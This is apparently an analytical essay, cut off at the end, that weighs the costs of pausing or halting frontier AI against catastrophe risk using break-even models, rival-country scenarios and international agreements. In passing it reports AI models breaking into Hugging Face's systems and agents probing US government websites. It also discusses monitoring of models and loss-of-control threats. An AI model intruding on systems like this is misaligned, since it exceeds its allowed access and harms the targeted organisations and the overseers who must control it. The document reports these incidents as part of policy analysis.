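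Much of the time needed to develop a drug goes into testing. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, calculated that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years to get from their first human trial to approval, and that only about 8% of drugs entering trials reach approval. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, so a perfect AI designer would have saved only two days.

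If a pause in AI development delays a drug's discovery by a year, the drug reaches patients a year later, even if testing takes ten years. The pause does little harm only where promising drugs are already waiting for money, trial sites and volunteers, because a drug discovered earlier would have had to wait anyway.

Stronger AI might still help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, which is close to the usual rate. The sample was small, and the drugs came from older AI methods.

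Even a proven cure can take years to reach people. Modern pills that cure most cases of hepatitis C first went on sale in 2013, yet the World Health Organization estimates that the disease killed about 240,000 people in 2022. A halt would not affect the distribution of such drugs, and scientists could still use existing models to look for new ones. The deaths attributable to a halt are therefore those that only stronger models would have prevented.

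### What the interruptions of 2026 cost

On 12 June, Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department barred it from giving foreigners access to them (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company cut off everyone. In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Fable returned on 1 July, which put the market back where it had been before the government stepped in, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

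Customers who fell back on older models lost the extra value of a better model for almost three weeks. A halt would withhold that same value, though this episode was not a pause in development. The public evidence does not quantify the loss.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar orders could seriously harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus's warning about "material revenue losses" refers to February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) expected the June order to cause wider damage, saying that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. These costs come largely from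 the order's suddenness, and a pause announced in advance and applied to every company should cause less damage of this kind.

OpenAI's interruptions were closer to a pause than a halt. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs continued. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that work on customer products also continued.

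OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The $4 million to $15 million in Forlini's article is outside experts' estimate of the cost of the computing power used to investigate the breach, so it should not be used as the cost of the pause. OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. OpenAI will still need that computing power after the pause, and so would a company that adopted the same safeguards without stopping.

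In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It barred internet access during frontier training and resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

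Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Current models remain available, and the company has moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Lotz adds that Anthropic would delay pretraining further if necessary.

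Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay weakens Anthropic's position, but the public may lose much less. Customers will get the next Claude model about six weeks late, and they will lose even less if a competitor sells something as good in the meantime. If all companies stopped together, customers could not switch, so the public would lose more than these cases suggest, but each company would lose less ground to competitors.

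### Idle computing power

The companies have committed large sums to chips and data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. If training stopped, Anthropic would probably still owe much of the $800 billion.

Who bears the loss depends on the contracts. If a company has to pay for the machines whether or not it uses them, its shareholders lose. If it can cancel, or runs out of money, the loss falls on the owners of the data centres, their lenders and the chipmakers. Society loses the work the machines could have done before they became obsolete, not the payments between companies.

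Suppose a company owns $100 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years, or $20 billion a year. If 40% of them sat unused for a year, the company would waste $8 billion of their value, minus what it saved on electricity. The true loss would probably be smaller, because in a pause of the kind the AI Futures Project describes, companies would use the chips to serve existing models, giving customers faster or cheaper service. Chips would sit idle only if customers did not want that much service.

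Adding the lost value of wasted training chips to the lost benefits of stronger AI would count the same loss twice, because the chips are valuable for the models they can produce. A long halt would also save money, since companies would stop building data centres for training and could invest elsewhere. Those savings reduce the cost of the halt, but estimates of what AI would add to the economy often omit them.

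### A range for one year

The table below shows the estimated cost of one year without stronger models, with existing ones still in use. The low column starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% over ten years, and the middle column starts from Aghion and Bunel's median of 0.68 points a year. Both figures cover AI in general, so these columns count only half of the gain, on the assumption that existing models would deliver the other half. The high column uses the full difference between Jones's 10% and the historical 2%, on the assumption that all of it would come from stronger models.

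The one-half and the numbers of deaths are guesses. The dollar amounts are probably too high, because they apply growth estimates made mostly for rich countries to a world output of $120 trillion. The economy would lose this output every year until it caught up, though in the high case the losses would start only when explosive growth would otherwise have begun. The low column looks too low, given how much AI has improved since the experiments behind it. The evidence on software releases and drug trials makes the high column unlikely for the next year or two but doesn't rule it out after that.

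| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth lost | 0.03 percentage points | 0.34 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
| Output missing after one year | About $40 billion | About $400 billion | About $9.6 trillion |
| Deaths from later treatments | Close to none | 2 million | 20 million |
| What stronger AI does for the economy | Makes a few existing tasks cheaper | Makes many existing tasks cheaper | Takes over research, with no lasting bottleneck |
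| What stronger AI does for medicine | Little, because trials are already full | Prevents one in twenty deaths from chronic disease | Prevents half of deaths from chronic disease |
| Share of the economic gain that existing models deliver anyway | Half | Half | None |

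## At what level of risk is a halt worth its cost?

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe run from far below 1% to about 50%, and a year without stronger models might cost $40 billion or $9.6 trillion in output. An analyst who trusts none of these figures can still use break-even analysis to work out how high the probability would have to be for a halt to be worth its cost. The analyst treats the probability as an unknown, sets the value of halting equal to the value of continuing, and solves the equation. People who disagree about the probability then only have to agree on whether it is above or below the break-even value.

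### How regulators use break-even analysis

Suppose an airport screening rule would cost $500 million a year, and the kind of attack it guards against would do $10 billion of damage. Nobody knows how likely an attack is. But the rule pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly probability by at least

$500 million ÷ $10 billion = 5 percentage points.

An official who is sure that such attacks happen less than once in fifty years can reject the rule, because the rule cannot lower an annual probability of less than 2% by 5 percentage points.

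The White House Office of Management and Budget recommends break-even analysis in Circular A-4, its guidance to US agencies, for cases where unquantifiable effects are likely to matter. This advice is in the 2003 version of the circular, which the office replaced in November 2023 but reinstated in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, argued in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that break-even analysis works best when an agency knows an upper or lower bound for the missing number. The airport official had such a bound, but with frontier AI, people dispute the bounds too. Most people could still decide if the break-even probability for a halt came out at 0.001% or 99%, but at 5% they would be back to arguing about forecasts.

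The method also has trouble when both the risk and the cost of a halt are unquantified. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes an October 2025 White House memo listing benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". The memo concerns the removal of rules, but an official could also treat the freedom lost in a halt as a cost that need not be quantified. The break-even probability would then depend on that cost, and anyone could set the probability as high as they liked.

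### The running example

In the running example, a halt is worth 100 and continuing is worth 150 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe. The two are equal when

150 × (1 − p) = 100, so p = 1/3.

Continuing has the higher expected value if the probability of catastrophe is below one in three, and a halt has the higher expected value if it is above. More generally, if staying at today's AI is worth S, success is worth A and catastrophe is worth 0, then

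break-even probability = 1 − S/A.

The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of S to A. With A at 100, it would be 67% if success were worth 300, 9% if success were worth 110, and about 1% if success were worth 101.

Many people will think one in three is far too high a risk to take with everyone's lives, and they can object to valuing success at 150. Decision theorists measure how much a person values an outcome by the gambles the person would accept to get it, so valuing success at 150 means accepting up to a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for it. Someone who would refuse any risk above 1% values success at about 101.

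For the formula to be informative, an analyst therefore has to measure the benefit of success another way. Bostrom counts years of life, and Jones combines life with consumption. Both assume that forgoing the technology removes all of the AI risk, but a real halt might not.

### Counting years of life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will kill the patient soon without it. He rejects the common comparison of AI development to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe.

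His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. It uses five symbols:

- x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once.
- m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence.
- m₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch.
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

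If the yearly risk of death stays at m, people live another 1/m years on average. For example, a constant risk of 2% a year gives an average of fifty years. Never launching therefore yields q₀/m₀ years, adjusted for quality, and launching yields (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

This is the same formula as in the running example, with q₀/m₀ in place of S and q₁/m₁ in place of A.

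Bostrom puts the average remaining life at 40 years, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For life after a successful launch he uses the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. With no difference in quality, the break-even probability is

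1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If success added only twenty years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. This matches the running example because the ratio of 60 to 40 is the same as that of 150 to 100. Doubling the quality of life after success would raise the 33% to 67%, but the 97% only to 98.6%.

The break-even probability stays high even if success would rarely bring 1,400-year lives. Suppose that only one success in ten brought lives that long, and the other nine brought 60 years. The average would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 60 = 194 years, and the break-even probability would fall from 97% to 79%. To get a low threshold, a critic has to think very long lives extremely unlikely even with superintelligence, or object to adding up years in this way.

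It is reasonable to object, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though their expected number of years would be the same if they refused. Bostrom allows for this in his later models, where each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before, at a rate typical of health economics research. Applying that rate to the simple model lowers the 97% to about 93% and the 33% to about 26%.

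Impatience makes a bigger difference. If people care 3% less about each year than about the one before it, 40 more years are worth 1 ÷ (1/40 + 0.03) ≈ 18 years of life now, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33, so the break-even probability drops from 97% to 44%. Bostrom uses 3% as his medium rate in models of when to launch. Philosophers have long debated whether it is reasonable to care less about one's own distant future.

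The simple model also leaves out some important facts about the choice:

- Waiting can make a launch safer. A patient who refuses surgery today can have it next year with a better surgeon, so a high threshold for "now or never" is not an argument against a pause.
- Medicine can improve without superintelligence, particularly as existing AI would stay in use during a halt. If better treatments raised the 40 years to 50, the threshold for a success worth 60 years would fall from 33% to 17%.
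- Misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Bostrom points out that this raises the tolerable probability of a failed launch. However, survivors who had permanently lost control of their future would also have suffered a catastrophe, and the model assigns no value to control.
- A halt has side effects. Work might move to secret projects or less cooperative countries, for example, and enforcement might require an oppressive state.

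Bostrom says that for such reasons his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The average break-even risk also hides large differences between people. If success added twenty years to every life, someone with nine years left would break even at a 69% risk (1 − 9/29), and a child with seventy years left at 22% (1 − 70/90). Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. No single threshold suits both groups, and a government that used the average would expose the child to a risk above the child's own break-even point.

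### Growth against extinction

Bostrom's simple model includes economic growth only as part of the quality of life. Jones puts growth at the centre of *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simpler model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a fixed chance of causing extinction each year. He considers chances of 1% and 2%, and says he made both up.

To compare growth with survival, Jones expresses the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year, so his figure of $250,000 for a year of life equals roughly 6 years of consumption. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10%, a gain of 0.10 years of consumption. At an extinction risk of 1%, the expected loss is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, so running it is worthwhile. At 2%, the loss is 0.12, so society should switch it off immediately.

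Even at a 1% risk, society should stop eventually. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. When it is worth 10, the expected loss reaches 0.10 and cancels the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with γ (gamma).

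| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c) years of consumption, which reaches 10 only when c is about 55. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57. A society with a γ of 2 stops after less than five years because it soon gains little from getting richer.

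Jones's other model is closer to a choice between continuing and halting. Society either adopts the AI, with a single chance of extinction at the start, or does without it forever. When γ is 2, a year of life at consumption c has a value of 7 − 1/c. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. People have a 1% risk of dying each year, so they live for 100 years on average, and a further 1% a year covers impatience and births. Adding up the value of all future years gives

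- without the AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325
- with the AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

The break-even probability is 1 − 325/341.7 ≈ 4.9%. If today's AI is worth 100, as in the running example, success is worth only about 105, even counting forty-year growth miracles and everything after them. When γ is close to 1, the same growth makes success worth about 154.

Jones repeats the calculation with two changes. One lets the AI halve the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average. The other lets it produce infinite consumption immediately, the most extreme version of what some economists call a singularity.

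| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by at most about 2 percentage points, because the value of a year of life has a ceiling. Longer lives raise it by more than 20 points. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change the number of years people live.

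Longer lives would matter nearly as much without any extra growth. If AI halved the death rate but the economy kept growing at 2%, the break-even probability would be about 26% when γ is 2. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth and raised growth to 10%, the break-even probability would be about 10%. Given how long clinical trials take and how many promising drugs fail, assuming a cut of a tenth is easier to defend than assuming a half, at least for the first decade or two.

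The same model helps explain why Bostrom's break-even probability is so high. With his 1,400-year lives, 10% growth and γ at 2, Jones's formula gives about 50%, compared with Bostrom's 97%. Most of the difference arises because Jones allows for impatience and births, which reduces the value of distant centuries.

Jones doubts the results for γ of 1 or less. He finds it unappealing that, at those values, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, and he points to a large economic literature that uses values above 1. If he is right, growth alone cannot justify more than a few percent of extinction risk, and the case for taking a larger risk depends on medical advances.

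Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the break-even probability. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If lifespans double, the lower rate raises it from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed. When he instead holds the number of births constant and applies no discounting, he finds that doubling lifespans would still justify a risk of up to 50%.

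Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person faces the same risk in both cases. He acknowledges that many people feel the chance of everyone dying is worse. For anyone who shares that feeling, a halt is worth its cost at a lower level of risk than he calculates.

### Paying for safety and stopping

A government that thinks the risk is below the threshold for a halt may still have good reason to spend heavily on reducing it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates the amount, starting from the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use about the same figure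 when they assess safety rules.

At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person (1% × $10 million), which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. The $10 million figure comes from studies of much smaller risks and cannot be applied to arbitrarily large ones. At a 10% risk, it would imply that people would pay $1 million each, which most do not have.

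How much people would pay to remove a risk also depends on whether money can remove it. In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP.

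Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, even though the calculation gives no weight to future generations. In 33% of the runs, it should spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In the main case, for instance, the best level would fall to zero if either the risk were 0.1% or spending were five times less effective.

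Jones assumes that people will develop AI and considers only what they should pay to make it safer, so these figures do not show that society should halt. Safety spending lowers the risk while keeping the benefits of success, which a halt would give up.

In the running example, suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Continuing is then worth 150 × 0.9 = 135. If money could remove the risk entirely, it would make sense to pay up to 15, the difference between 150 and 135. A halt would also remove the risk, but it would give up the 50 that success would add to the current 100. Someone can therefore consistently pay 10 for safety research and reject a halt. In general, removing the risk is worth 150p, where p is the probability of catastrophe, so a halt breaks even when p is one in three.

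The $10 million figure also gives a threshold when the benefits are smaller than Jones's 10% growth. Suppose a halt lowers growth by 0.34 percentage points a year, the middle estimate of what stronger models would add. An average American would lose about $290 in the first year, $580 in the second, and so on, for a total of about $61,000 over twenty years. Dividing by $10 million gives a break-even probability of 0.6%. Over forty years, the loss is about $237,000 and the break-even probability is 2.4%.

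Medical benefits raise these figures. If stronger AI would prevent 2 million deaths a year worldwide, a twenty-year halt would result in the deaths of about 0.5% of humanity, raising the threshold to roughly 1.1%. This calculation ignores discounting, treats every death alike, and assumes that stronger AI turns out to be a useful but ordinary technology. On these assumptions, a risk of 5%, the median answer to two of the three questions in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would be several times the level that justifies a halt.

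In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare scenarios that range from extinction to abundance. They conclude that even a small chance of extinction justifies large investments in safety, and that in some scenarios a representative person would prefer never to develop AI that can replace all human labour.

### The price of one year

Most serious proposals are for a delay rather than a permanent halt. For a delay, the break-even calculation is instead of how much each year of waiting must reduce the risk.

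About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of humanity. If successful AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, each year of delay would result in the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive. On a simple count of lives, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.2%.

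If only deaths are counted, 0.75% is close to an upper bound, because no treatment would prevent every death and even a perfect one would take years to test and distribute. The rate would be about 0.24 percentage points with 20 million preventable deaths a year, the high estimate for stronger AI, and about 0.024 with 2 million.

Counting deaths also treats an old person's death from heart disease as equal to a child's death in a catastrophe. This is fair if success would give everyone 1,400 years, since both lose about the same amount of life. But if success would add only twenty years, a person who just misses the treatment loses twenty years, while the average person killed in a catastrophe loses sixty, the forty they would have had anyway plus the twenty extra. The rate then falls from 0.75 to 0.25 points.

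The death count omits some costs of delay, so the true rate could also be higher. People would go without the other benefits of stronger AI for a year, and a war or pandemic during that time could leave the world less able to handle the technology safely.

Bostrom's models imply an even higher death rate. With an average of 40 remaining years and a constant risk of death, 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the true share. This doesn't affect the comparison of "now" with "never", because only the average number of remaining years matters there. But it overstates how many people would die during a short delay, since most people alive today are too young to be at much risk in the next few years.

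Participants in an online forum debate about pausing AI disagreed about how much a year of delay would have to reduce existential risk to be justified. One proposed 0.1 percentage points. Another thought that far too tolerant of risk, and doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% chance of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner. They suggested that society's own threshold was closer to 0.01 percentage points.

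The participant who proposed 0.1 was mostly worried that a crisis during the delay would lead to worse management of AI. Deaths from disease had little to do with it. If they had been the only cost, the participant would have gone down to 0.002, a very low number that reflects a strong concern for humanity's long-term future. After this explanation, the critic agreed that 0.1 made sense.

A third participant thought common sense supports a rate closer to 1, because societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. The first replied that people seem to care more about children living full lives than about old people avoiding death from ageing. On this view, the yearly death rate of people in their thirties, about 0.25% in the United States, is a better starting point, and halving it to reflect the greater concern for children gives roughly 0.1. The third answered that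 a large share of medical research aims to help older people, and the first partly conceded the point.

People's spending is weak evidence for any of these rates. Nobody has offered voters a choice between a year of medical progress and lowering extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and low spending on preventing extinction may only mean that few people have thought about it.

The choice of rate can still determine whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose a five-year pause would halve the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 2.5%, a reduction of 2.5 points. At a rate of 0.1 points per year, the pause is easily worthwhile because it has to reduce the risk by only 0.5 points, but at 0.75 it would have to reduce the risk by 3.75 points, which is more than it achieves. The first and third participants disagreed even more about how much a pause would reduce the risk. The first thought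 a well-timed pause of five years or less could easily halve it, while the third expected even a long delay to reduce it only slightly. If the third is right, a pause is worthwhile at almost none of these rates.

### What moves the threshold most

The break-even probability of a halt depends most on how long people live after a success, and then on how much they discount later years. Economic growth has little effect unless γ is close to 1. At a 5% probability of catastrophe, someone who accepts Jones's model with γ at 2 should be almost indifferent between halting and continuing if AI brings only 10% growth, and should clearly prefer to continue if AI also doubles lifespans.

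The table changes one assumption at a time. The rows on discounting and quality of life apply Bostrom's formula to "now or never", and the rows with γ come from Jones's model of a single risk.

| Assumption | Change | What stays fixed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average remaining life after success | 60 to 1,400 years | 40 years without superintelligence, no discounting | 33% to 97% |
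| Discounting of later years | None to 3% a year | 1,400 years after success | 97% to 44% |
| Quality of life after success | Same as now to twice as good | 60 years after success | 33% to 67% |
| Curvature of utility (γ) | 1.01 to 2 | 10% growth, no change in lifespan | 35% to 4.9% |
| Lifespan in Jones's model | 100 to 200 years | 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% to 29% |
| Economic growth after success | 10% a year to infinite consumption | No change in lifespan, γ = 2 | 4.9% to 7.1% |

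## How much of the risk would a halt remove?

The break-even calculations so far assume that a halt removes all the risk from AI, but a real halt might remove only part of it. If the probability of catastrophe is 10% when everyone continues and 8% after a halt, the halt lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. Weighing the full 10% against the cost of the halt would overstate the benefit by a factor of five.

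How much risk a halt removes depends mostly on who stops, because anyone who carries on can build the same dangerous systems.

### One company

If one frontier company stops, its competitors can catch up within a few months, and its customers and researchers can move to them in the meantime.

Slowing development achieves even less than halting it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's two measures, a 14-day wait and a six-week delay to pretraining. If the wait stayed in force while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research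 continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

A company can also affect risk by influencing its competitors. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, other companies soon take an interest in it, and that this works best for the leading company. If Anthropic stopped, it would lose much of that influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company also makes its competitors race faster to superintelligence. Nobody has measured either effect. The case for one company stopping alone therefore depends on whether others would follow.

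### One country

The US government could stop every American company at once, which would leave China as the main rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is 4 to 8 months ahead in raw capability, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. Chinese companies make much of their progress by using algorithms discovered in the US and by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have fewer advances to learn from or steal.

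If China is six months behind the US and would take a year to catch up after a US halt, it would be moving at about half its present speed. Suppose that dangerous AI is two years of work beyond today's best American models, so that the US would reach it in two years without a halt. After a halt, China would need one year to reach today's American models, and then two more years to reach dangerous AI at the present American speed, or four at half that speed. On these numbers, a US halt would delay dangerous AI by one to three years. It would prevent dangerous AI only if China also decided to stop.

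Estimates of the American lead over China differ partly because people measure different things. Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind and says that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese laboratories back. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, rather than a few months of research. As AI improves, a country can turn computing power into more AI researchers and more experiments, so the US could slow down and still speed up again later.

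Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the US could not. An older AI Futures Project post shows why pooling matters. It estimated that China was only 3 to 6 months behind, even though the US had five times as much computing power, because each country's chips were spread over many companies. Google, which probably had the most chips, held about 15% of the world's advanced computing power. If the US had nine times as much computing power as China and split it evenly among four companies, each company would still have more than twice as much as China with all its chips pooled. But chips help a country only if it is willing to use them, so Parrack's argument supports pacing much better than it supports a halt.

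The lead also depends on policy. In May 2026 Anthropic, which would gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, published two scenarios for 2028. In the first, democracies are far ahead because governments tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation. In the second, China is close to the frontier because they did not. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion doubted that the US could stop distillation completely, but noted that Chinese laboratories still rely heavily on American computing power.

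Racing ahead might not protect the US lead over China. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from able to keep out state-backed hackers, so China could steal superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If the US slowed down and used the time to improve security, it might have a larger lead at the level of capability where the lead matters most.

### A rival in the running example

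The running example can include a rival. Suppose that after a halt, a rival builds the stronger AI anyway with probability q, and that it carries the same probability of catastrophe, p, and is worth the same 150 if it succeeds. Then

- value of continuing = 150(1 − p)
- value of halting = (1 − q) × 100 + q × 150(1 − p)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

gain from halting = (1 − q) × [100 − 150(1 − p)].

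The part in square brackets is the gain from a halt when there is no rival. A rival multiplies this gain by 1 − q, which does not change its sign, so the break-even probability is still 1/3. At a 40% probability of catastrophe, for example, continuing is worth 90. A halt gains 10 if there is no rival, 5 if q is 0.5, and 1 if q is 0.9.

The small size of the gain matters if the halt has costs of its own, such as enforcement. If those costs come to 2 units, the break-even probability is 34.7% without a rival but 46.7% when q is 0.9, so a halt that others will probably undo must have low costs to be worthwhile.

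People may also value a rival's success less than their own, perhaps because they expect the rival to keep most of the benefits or to use its power against them. If the rival's success is worth only 110 to us, the two options are equal when

150(1 − p) = (1 − q) × 100 + q × 110(1 − p).

Moving the last term to the left gives

(1 − p)(150 − 110q) = 100(1 − q),

and therefore

p = 1 − 100(1 − q)/(150 − 110q).

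When q is 0.5, the break-even probability is 1 − 50/95, or about 47%. When q is 0.9, it is about 80%, because a halt would mostly lead to a worse winner.

The figure of 110 needs a justification. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, given that manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should expect the US to keep control of an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant. If its builders lose control of it, the result is a catastrophe whichever country built it, and the example already values a catastrophe at 0.

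The rival's AI might be safer or more dangerous than ours. The table shows how much this changes the break-even probability when q is 0.5.

| Rival's probability of catastrophe | Value of the rival's success to us | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same as ours | 150 | 33% |
| Same as ours | 110 | 47% |
| Half of ours | 150 | 22% |
| Half of ours | 110 | 37% |
| Twice ours, up to 100% | 150 | 67% |

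A rival could become more careful after a US halt because it would no longer have to hurry. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure to hurry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety builds its AI first. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, a team's own success is worth 1, and another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

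Suppose two teams know that one leads the other by g in skill. If the leader chooses a safety level s, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, the follower can overtake only by accepting a safety level just below s − g. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the follower, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore gains by overtaking only if s − g > (1 − e)s, or s > g/e, so the leader can choose any safety level up to g/e without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), that limit is a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. If e falls to 0.25, the same lead allows 80%. Better relations between the US and China could thus reduce risk even if neither halted development.

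### A verified international agreement

An agreement that included every country able to build frontier AI would lower q much further. The AI Futures Project thinks that domestic pacing can gain about a year at most unless China independently does something similar, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, compares the risk that would remain under four scenarios. "Bad lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

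| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgments without probabilities attached. The top row describes a halt that countries have agreed to and enforce, and the institute lists "difficult to implement" among the halt's disadvantages. To estimate what attempting a halt would achieve, an analyst has to average that row with the outcomes if negotiations fail or someone cheats.

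Evading a halt probably gets easier with time. Researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with fewer chips, and a ban on large training runs would not by itself stop that research. Suppose that building dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips today and that the number halves every year. If inspectors can reliably find any data centre with more than 10,000 chips, a hidden project becomes possible in the fourth year, when the requirement falls to 6,250. A long halt would therefore need stricter monitoring every year, or limits on research as well as on chips.

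Chips also pile up during a halt if companies keep making them. If the stock doubled every year for five years and better algorithms made each chip 1.5 times as useful every year, developers would end up with

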